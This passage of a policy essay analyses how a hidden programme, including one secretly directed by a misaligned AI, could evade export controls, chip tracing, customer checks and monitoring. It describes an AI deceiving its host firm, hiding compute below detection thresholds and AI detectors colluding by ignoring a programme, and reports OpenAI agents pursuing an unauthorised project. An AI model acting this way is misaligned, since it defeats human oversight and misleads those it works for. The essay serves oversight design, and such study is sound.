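Prosecutors have brought larger cases as the trade has grown. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. According to Reuters (2025), the US Justice Department announced action in December against a smuggling operation that included H200s, Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip, on the same day President Donald Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

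The biggest case so far concerns Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the company, including a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company that was passing them on to China, and the indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth there. According to Epoch AI, American officials had put shipments to the front company on hold long before the case became public, so the export agency had noticed at least part of the scheme.

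Enforcement seems to have made smuggling more expensive. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the crackdown had pushed the grey-market price of an Nvidia B300 server in China to about $1 million, nearly double the American list price. That markup is a significant expense for someone buying thousands of servers, but it would not deter a well-funded buyer who needs only a few.

The export agency has few resources compared with the smugglers it pursues. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, when the agency's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, and proposes that only certified distributors and approved shippers handle the chips.

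On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had followed the law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling was done far down the supply chain, by "our customers' customers' customer".

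Much of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Huang said Nvidia had tried to inspect the company's shipments, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before being set up, and had the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to check every box. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

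The supplier's check on Megaspeed had some effect, because the company lost access to more chips after it blocked an inspection, but by then it already had a great many. Senators want to know whether the government had warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what Nvidia knew. As with the tubes for Iraq, much of the argument is about who received a warning and what they did with it.

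### The chip rules now, and China's draft

American policy on chip exports to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and it lifted the restriction in July. In December Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Two months later an American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Congress is now considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls.

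The rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries, as long as they are not under sanctions and do not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same gap matters for a hidden AI programme, because an AI that could rent computing power through a respectable company would not need to smuggle chips.

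In October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. They would cover a Chinese company that installed a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who used the model through a website. They would also exempt technology that is already public, so a foreign host could still download an open Chinese model.

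### What would a hidden AI programme set off?

Export controls apply at borders. A Californian firm that buys a Californian machine needs no export licence, whatever the firm plans to do with it, and the same is generally true of a German firm buying in Germany. In a rich country with many suppliers, an AI's host could therefore equip much of a laboratory without any export-control official knowing.

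If the host imported equipment, the official would mainly check what it was, where it was going and who was buying it. Most of what an ordinary chemistry or biology laboratory uses is not on any control list. A biotechnology company with real staff in a friendly country would look like thousands of other customers.

The paperwork would be even less useful if the AI had deceived the firm hosting it, because nobody at the firm would have to lie. Bull's company concealed what its tubes were for, but managers who sincerely believed that their AI was developing a new catalyst could honestly sign an end-user statement. The firm's bank records would match the statement, and an inspector would find the equipment installed where it should be.

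A catch-all rule would not solve this problem unless someone had a reason to be suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 orders for laboratory equipment serves a hidden programme. Even a check that flagged 90% of those orders and only 1% of innocent ones would produce about 1,100 false alarms for each hidden order it caught. If the hidden order looked just like an ordinary one, the check would be no more likely to flag it than any other order.

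Controls would hinder some hosts more than others. A small state with few domestic suppliers would have to import nearly everything, and if it were under sanctions, a foreign government might refuse it a licence for that reason alone. A host that tried to import tens of thousands of advanced chips would also attract attention, because the chips are on export control lists and their makers now have strong reasons to ask where they go. An AI that needed nuclear material or specialised military equipment would face the strictest checks.

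A supplier's engineer would be more likely than a customs officer to notice an AI that needed only a well-equipped laboratory. The firm Walter Somers noticed a problem with an order before the government did, because it knew its trade and the customer would not answer a simple question. The AI's host would seldom give a supplier that kind of clue, unless it began to order things that its stated research could not explain.

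## Does AI help those who hide a programme more than those who look for it?

The earlier detection estimate of 16% a year comes from seven programmes that all began before modern AI. The real rate is now lower if AI has made hiding easier, and higher if it has made searching easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) mathematically modelled this contest between hiding and searching for governments that secretly try to build nuclear weapons.

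Technologies such as simulation software, 3D printing and general-purpose AI make a secret programme easier to carry out or conceal. Allison and Herzog focus most on AI because it could replace some of the experts a government would otherwise have to find. Satellites, sensors, inspections and software that combines evidence from different sources help those looking for such a programme.

Companies continually improve the first group for commercial reasons. Governments and international bodies pay for most of the second group, usually after a crisis. For example, they gave inspectors wider powers after discovering Iraq's programme, and found new ways to combine trade and shipping data after the Khan network was exposed. Allison and Herzog therefore draw the hiders' progress as a smooth curve and the searchers' progress as a series of steps.

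### How the model works

The model gives each side a score in invented units. *P*(*t*) is the hiders' ability to avoid detection in year *t*, and *D*(*t*) is the searchers' ability to detect them. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*).

The hiders start at 20 and the searchers at 50, so the index starts at −30. The hiders' score then follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and levels off near a ceiling:

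*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)).

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate. The ceiling of 120 is there because even a perfect design needs materials and equipment. The searchers' score rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 points in year 7.

The index determines the chance that the searchers detect an attempt:

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

This chance never falls below 10%, because some evidence may always come out. It drops sharply from 98% when the hiders are 10 points behind to 55% when the two sides are level and 12% when the hiders are 10 points ahead.

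The main equation adds up the attempts that escape detection over *T* years:

*R*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *λ*(*t*) × [1 − Pr(detection at *t*)] d*t*.

*λ* is the rate at which governments worldwide start secret attempts. Allison and Herzog set it at 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. *R* is the expected number of undetected attempts, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*).

### Three speeds of progress

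Allison and Herzog simulate ten years at each of three growth rates for the hiders. They then repeat each simulation with a "moonshot" for the searchers, which consists of three larger upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and a sharper response to the index. In further runs, more governments make an attempt once the hiders are far ahead, which can raise *λ* up to four times its starting value.

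| Scenario | Doubling time of hiding technology | Hiders overtake, with usual upgrades | Usual upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | After 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | After 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | After 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

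*The last four columns give the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.*

Better detection is very effective when AI improves slowly but almost useless when it improves fastest. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest scenario, governments would gain more by restricting the technology itself or reducing other countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

Much of this follows from the date when the hiders overtake the searchers. After that, almost every attempt has a 90% chance of escaping, so each remaining year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to *R*. With limited AI, 3.7 years remain, which gives 0.17, the same as the full simulation.

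The date also makes the moonshot's best result look less secure. By year 10 of the limited AI scenario, the searchers lead the hiders by 82 points to 80. If the simulation continued without another upgrade, the hiders would overtake them about four months later.

### Where the numbers come from

Very few of the inputs are measurements. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores, the ceiling and the size of the upgrades, and they acknowledge that the figures for extra attempts rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". They chose the 0.4 in the detection formula to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. Nobody knows how often inspectors would meet that target against a secret site.

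The attempt rate has more support. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten countries could build a bomb and that each has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year, or about 0.05 a year in total. As a check, they count the secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, excluding two that began earlier, and get 0.06 a year. But this count, like the table of seven programmes, can't include any that nobody found.

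The growth rates come from other technologies. The fastest rate assumes that hiding technology improves as quickly as some AI capabilities, which were doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at only about 131 days, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months.

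With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the hiders would overtake the searchers in less than seven months, before the moonshot's first upgrade. The ten-year risk would still rise only from 33% to about 35%, because it can't go above 36% unless governments make more attempts. Nobody has shown that the ability to hide a laboratory improves as quickly as METR's scores.

The article is also inconsistent about the 10% minimum chance of detection. According to the main text, raising the minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90% to 85%, which would cut the risk by about 6%. The appendix is consistent with the smaller effect.

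A larger problem is that the model has no detection lag, which makes it too pessimistic about the searchers' odds. Searchers get one chance in the model to catch each attempt, whereas a real programme has to stay hidden year after year. If the 10% minimum applied every year, searchers would have a 41% chance of finding a five-year programme, even if the hiders were far ahead.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that governments could easily absorb new technologies into a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already on sale everywhere, so most countries will have people who know how to use it. Libya's unopened crates support Montgomery's doubt, unless AI could have made up for the missing expertise.

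### What AI has done for the searchers

The clearest measured improvement is in a narrow task, checking video from nuclear sites. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, review thousands of hours of it to make sure that nobody has diverted material. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new AI tool cuts the events they must review closely from 700 to 11 in a six-month period without missing anything important. The tool only helps at sites where inspectors already have cameras, so it would not have helped with Iraq's undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

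Satellites cover places where inspectors cannot go. Jung (2026), in *Watching Trade from Space*, trained a model to estimate a port's trade from radar images, lights at night and the port's physical features. For ports that were not in its training data, the model's rankings had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.71 with the real ones, where 1 would be perfect. When Jung applied the method to Russia after the 2022 sanctions, radar still showed activity at western ports that no longer appeared in ship transponder records.

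That would help an investigator notice that a sanctioned country was importing more than it admitted. But the method measures how busy a port is and can't identify what is in a container. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty in Iran. In February 2026, The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the IAEA had used commercial satellite images to observe activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not confirm what the activity was for without access to the sites.

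Trade records contain more detail. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project that used machine learning on public data to look for illicit nuclear trade. Lee, Lim and Yim found in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* that trade data can help predict which countries pose a proliferation risk. For *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) searched 100,000 records for odd prices, huge shipments and vague descriptions, and marked 1,288 shipments as priorities for customs officers. The search also picked up a surge in very large shipments when an American law changed in 2021. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many of the 1,288 shipments broke any rules.

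The most careful test is *Project Hertha*, which the BIS Innovation Hub ran with the Bank of England. It hid 2,000 money-laundering schemes in artificial records of 308 million payments between 1.8 million accounts. Banks that watched only their own customers found 44% of the criminal accounts, and an AI system that could follow payments between all the banks found 39%. When the banks also used the AI's findings, they found 12% more criminal accounts than they had alone, which brought their share to roughly half. The improvement was 26% for kinds of scheme that were not in the AI's training data.

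Criminals held 1% of the accounts, and each system flagged 1% of all accounts. If a system found 44% of the criminal accounts, more than half of the accounts it flagged therefore belonged to innocent customers. Hidden AI programmes would presumably be much rarer than money laundering, so a far higher share of flags would be false alarms.

The project also left out company accounts, which an AI's host would use. It found that algorithms needed confirmed past cases to work well, and nobody has a confirmed case of a company secretly serving an AI. For now, investigators would have to train their systems on cases of smuggling and money laundering and hope that an AI's purchases looked similar.

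We can't tell from these tests whether AI has added 5 points or 12 to the searchers' score, because no one has published a trial of the tools on a real hidden programme.

### An AI with aims of its own

Allison and Herzog treat AI as a tool that governments use. In an endnote, they exclude autonomous AI with its own goals, which they call "a different class of risk phenomenon". Their model therefore can't estimate how likely a misaligned AI would be to stay hidden, although some of their reasoning still applies.

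Replacing skilled staff with AI would help anyone hiding a programme, because fewer people would know enough to report it. Insiders revealed both Biopreparat and the underground plant at Dimona. If AI replaced nine in ten of the people who knew a secret, a small yearly risk of a leak would fall by about 90% under Grimes's formula.

The searchers' starting lead is harder to apply to a misaligned AI. They begin 30 points ahead because governments have spent decades learning to find nuclear programmes, but nobody has a comparable system for finding an ordinary laboratory that serves an AI. If both sides started at 20 points, the hiders would be ahead almost from the first day at all three speeds of progress.

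The rate of attempts by governments does not carry over to AI at all, because ten governments make their decisions more or less separately, while copies of the same AI may all reach the same decision. There might be no attempts for years and then dozens within a month, a pattern that an average of one every 20 years would describe poorly.

### Detectors that depend on AI

In the model, an upgrade always helps the searchers. That may be false if the upgrade is an AI that wants the hidden programme to succeed. Banks, customs services and intelligence agencies may well buy their AI from the same few companies, so the AI hiding the programme and the AI searching for it could be copies of the same system.

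Wijk and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to help review an attack it had taken part in. There is no evidence that it deliberately hid anything, but deliberate omissions would have been hard to notice.

In year 6 of the model's limited AI scenario, the moonshot has raised the searchers' score from 50 to 82, and detection is almost certain. Suppose that all 32 extra points come from AI systems that secretly ignore one particular programme. The score against that programme is still 50, and the chance of detecting it is about 30%. That chance would have been about 71% with the usual, smaller upgrades and no dependence on AI. Officials would also be overconfident, because the systems would still be detecting all the other programmes.

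This would require the detecting AI to recognise the programme, want to protect it and behave normally the rest of the time. Copies of the hiding AI are the most likely to do all three. A model from another developer might report the programme instead, as the loyal American AI does in the AI Futures Project's 2026 story.

Simpler tools carry much less of this risk. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Euratom video tool, which combines an existing image model with a small classifier that inspectors train for each camera. The tool sorts pictures and cannot plan a cover-up. A general-purpose agent that chooses leads, reads the files and writes the report has far more opportunity to conceal something. But even a simple tool could be unsafe if such an agent wrote its software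 or selected its training examples.

An honest detector can also fail if someone gives it false evidence. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists AI-generated fake information and manipulated satellite images among the risks for inspectors who use AI.

### Checks that do not wait for the AI

Suppose an AI system would normally catch 90% of hidden programmes, and human investigators working separately would catch 30%. Together they would catch 93%, so the investigators would normally add only three percentage points. But if the AI deliberately ignored a programme, the investigators would still have a 30% chance of finding it. They would have no chance if they looked only at cases the AI had flagged.

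Euratom's inspectors could guard against this without much work. Of every 700 events, the tool selects 11 for review and sets aside 689. If inspectors also reviewed a random 10% of the 689, they would have about 80 events to review instead of 700. A suspicious event among the 689 would have a 10% chance of being in the sample. If there were one every six months, the inspectors would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one within five years.

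Investigators could also plant fake cases to test whether the AI reports them. This would expose a careless system more reliably than a deceptive one, since recent models often recognise tests. Using models from several developers would help too, as long as the models did not all share the same flaw or cooperate with one another.

The best evidence would come from outside the AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Under a Cold War missile treaty, for example, inspectors distinguished types of missile by measuring neutrons. Researchers have no equally accepted way to examine an AI and establish that it is safe.

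Investigators can still count equipment, follow it from seller to buyer and interview the people who work with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends inspections, whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which track who has held an item. These checks are independent of the AI only if people choose some of the sites and witnesses themselves and keep records that it cannot alter.

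## What monitoring would catch a programme directed by an AI?

To catch a programme directed by an AI, someone has to find the facility or the purchases and, separately, recognise that an AI with its own aims is directing them. Inspectors who got into a hidden laboratory could count the instruments and interview the staff within a few days, but they might still leave without learning that an AI had planned the work for reasons unknown to its owner.

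Most existing monitoring helps only with finding a programme. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides checks on exported AI chips into three kinds, covering where the chips are, who has them and what they are doing. Managers deceived by an AI could honestly pass all three, just as they could sign an end-user statement in good faith.

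Investigators who found a secret laboratory would probably assume it was protecting trade secrets or working on a government project, and this mistake could weaken their response. Authorities don't raid a company merely for having trade secrets, and governments sometimes tolerate a friendly country's secret projects, as the United States did with Israel's nuclear programme at Dimona. Investigators might also think of the AI as a tool, and so remove the managers but leave it running the equipment.

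| Kind of monitoring | Who runs it | In force in December 2026? | Could it reveal that an AI is in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracing and data-centre detection | Researchers, export agencies and intelligence services | Partly; no general duty to verify where chips are | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies and data centres | Partly; American rules cover some foreign customers | Only if the provider examines what the customer runs |
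| DNA-order screening | DNA-synthesis companies | Largely voluntary | No |
| Reports of suspicious payments | Banks | Yes, in most countries | No |
| Company-ownership registers | Governments | Yes in Britain and the EU; very limited in the United States | No |
| Whistleblower channels | Regulators and employers | Yes, but protection varies | Yes, if staff can tell |
| AI incident reports | AI developers | Yes in California and the EU | Yes, if the developer can see what the AI does |
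| Intelligence gathering | Governments | Yes | Possibly, with the AI's records or a copy of it |

### AI chips and data centres

Researchers can trace most advanced AI chips to an owner but have located far fewer of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these (78%) to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit any single hidden data centre to roughly a million chips, far more than the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s that U3, the AI in Clymer's story, hides on.

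Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that housed only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Smaller ones are harder to find because they use less power, employ fewer people and need less unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how the outward signs fade:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What an outsider could see | Data centres at least this big worldwide |
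|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody is trying to hide the building, outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but detection gets much worse below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

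The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test of a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one test cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. They also left out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which might be able to do some of the same work.

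The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reaches a less optimistic conclusion about finding even large sites. It recommends publicly available satellite images for following construction at a known location, but describes them as poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The two conclusions are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country, where even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

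Photographs can reveal that a company is breaking a rule. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, when the permits on offer covered only 15. But they could not have shown what the computers inside were doing or on whose behalf.

Research that improves AI may be particularly hard to find. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges it harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. For example, about half of the new methods behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

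Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need far more computing power to test them. An AI trying to improve itself could therefore hide its early experiments more easily than its final training run.

### Chips that report where they are

Several American politicians want advanced chips to include a way to verify that they have stayed where the buyer said they would be. In the most widely discussed method, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

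*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges such tracking feasible at a "non-trivial" cost. CSET expects it to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its significant shortcomings. The centre also recommends backing up the tracking signals with physical inspections.

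The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a check of this kind on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

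In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the bill lets officials choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as Dimona's staff did. Rehman also objects that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to introduce the requirement, which is a long time when AI is advancing so quickly.

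Even a perfect location check would detect only chips that had been moved, so it would miss an AI that used its host's chips at their approved address.

### Checks on customers

An AI's host could also rent computing power, and the chips would then stay in the provider's data centre. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reduced Chinese companies' freedom to rent American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries.

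CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres must therefore investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service because the export agency has long held that its powers do not cover cloud services, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency that power, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported in July that the act was still moving through Congress.

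Under this rule, a data centre would have no reason to hesitate over a Danish biotechnology firm with Danish owners, whatever the firm's AI was planning. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more general rule, which would have made American cloud companies identify all their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not finalised. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* reported that cloud companies had opposed an earlier plan for such checks.

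*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that know-your-customer checks would close the gap through which Chinese organisations reached restricted computing power unnoticed. That is a good argument when customers lie about who they are. But an AI's host might be telling the truth, and the provider would then have to examine what the host was running, which is much more intrusive than asking for a name and address.

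Companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying and who they are. Many of the largest belong to a consortium, founded in 2009, whose members compare orders with lists of dangerous organisms. Screening is still largely voluntary. In 2024 the American government announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise the rules. Screening can stop a dangerous order before it ships, but it checks only for known biological hazards, so it would not flag a harmless protein, a new alloy or a robot part.

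Contract laboratories must follow rules on safety and hazardous materials, but they generally have no duty to find out who designed an experiment or why. A laboratory could therefore lawfully test a piece of a hidden project without asking.

### Who owns the company?

Banks in most countries must report suspicious payments to the authorities. The banks look for signs of crime, sanctions-breaking and money with no plausible source. If an AI paid for its laboratory with money from fraud, a bank might well notice. But a bank would have very little to report about a company that earned its money legally and spent it on instruments.

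Investigators can use ownership registers to find the people behind a company. Britain's register is open to everyone. The EU's highest court ended general public access to European registers in 2022, though journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still apply for access. In 2021 the United States passed a law requiring a register, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the requirement then covered only foreign companies registered to do business there.

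Determined investigators can learn more about who owns a company than a register shows. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, mapped the corporate ownership behind a large importer of AI chips that was already under American scrutiny. But ownership research stops once it identifies a person, because the law treats people as the ultimate owners of companies. If an AI had persuaded a company's real owners to follow its plans, the register would list them correctly and investigators would have no reason to look further.

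### Would an employee report it?

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of detecting secret AI projects. Whistleblower channels are cheap, need no new technology and can reveal activity that outsiders cannot see. Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

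A bill to reward people who report export-control violations passed the US Senate in May 2026 but had not yet passed the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). California already protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The EU has wider protection for people who report breaches of its laws, including its AI law.

All these channels depend on someone realising something is wrong. Vanunu knew he was working in a secret plutonium plant, but a technician who follows an AI's instructions in an ordinary laboratory may have nothing illegal to report. Taking orders from an AI is also becoming normal. The technician might still notice that the AI kept ordering experiments unrelated to the company's product, or that it gave the managers a different account of the work. The technician would probably tell a manager first, and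 a manager who trusted the AI might ask it for an explanation.

A reporting channel would be better at catching a programme directed by an AI if it accepted accounts of odd AI behaviour as well as evidence of crimes. It would then receive many more complaints about harmless mistakes, and officials would need time and technical knowledge to sort through them.

### What an AI's developer can see

A developer that runs an AI on its own computers is best placed to recognise that the AI has its own aims. It has records of what the user asked for and what the AI did, often with some of the AI's reasoning, which a supplier or a bank would never see. If a user asked for a catalyst and the AI spent half its effort on something else, the developer could notice the difference by comparing the request with the AI's work.

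Developers don't always check what their models are doing in time. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days on a project the company had not authorised. A developer would also see little of what a model did if someone had stolen or downloaded it and was running it elsewhere. Even with full records, the developer might not know what was happening in the customer's laboratory, or which instructions had come from a person.

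Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. A Californian law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer in order to escape controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Unlike most of the other rules discussed here, this one is aimed directly at recognising a misaligned AI.

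The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its regulators gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and it has commercial and legal reasons to decide that a borderline case does not qualify.

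Consistent reports would help investigators see whether the same behaviour appears in several places. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, note that three organisations' reports on the incidents of July 2026 varied greatly in detail and rigour. They ask what a standard form should contain, and how outsiders could tell a model's own behaviour from the effects of badly written instructions.

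A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security specialists, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. The respondents were clear that no institution had a mechanism for acting on signs that people were losing control of an AI. Asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 26% thought this difficult or impossible and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI and AISI disclosed July's incidents, so they might be more worried now.

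### Intelligence services

Intelligence services can combine satellite pictures, intercepted messages, payment records and informants, and they can work in countries that would not admit inspectors. Scher notes that some arms-control treaties forbid countries from interfering with one another's monitoring satellites and similar equipment. But intelligence services cannot watch every company, and they would have little reason to investigate an ordinary biotechnology firm.

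Spying on a host's managers would not reveal aims that the AI had hidden from them. To discover those aims, an intelligence service would need the AI's records, a copy of the AI to test, or an employee who had seen it contradict itself. The service might need the developer's help to get and interpret the records, but some services would be reluctant to risk revealing a secret investigation to the developer.

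Scher describes how the search would also become harder once AI can do most AI research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can currently make important contributions to the most advanced research, and an intelligence service can watch whom they meet and where they go. With AI doing most of the work, a secret project may need only chips, and there would be few or no researchers whose conference attendance or resignations could reveal it.

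### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a country has a million buyers of laboratory equipment and computing power, and 100 of them are supplying a hidden programme. A check that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of the flags would be correct. If each flag took five hours to investigate, the whole list would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people.

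Now suppose that investigators look only at buyers flagged by two independent checks, or by three, each as accurate as the first:

| Number of checks that flag the buyer | True cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The improvement is large, but requiring flags from all three checks misses 27 of the 100 true cases, compared with 10 for one check. Investigators could miss fewer by quickly reviewing buyers with two flags and saving full inspections for those with three.

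The calculation is valid only if the checks' errors are independent. A young, secretive company with foreign investors might look odd to its bank, its cloud provider and its equipment supplier for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the innocent companies on the first list, about 5,000 false alarms would remain, and only 1.6% of the flags would be correct. A third check by another bank would probably add little. An employee's complaint, an unexplained electricity bill and a supplier's doubts about an order are more likely to be independent.

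Someone also has to see all three. With Iraq's giant gun, officials in one government failed to connect the orders placed with two suppliers. Banks, cloud companies and AI developers would find it even harder to share their suspicions, because privacy and competition laws limit what they may tell one another. A government office could collect the reports, but it would then hold a lot of information about innocent companies.

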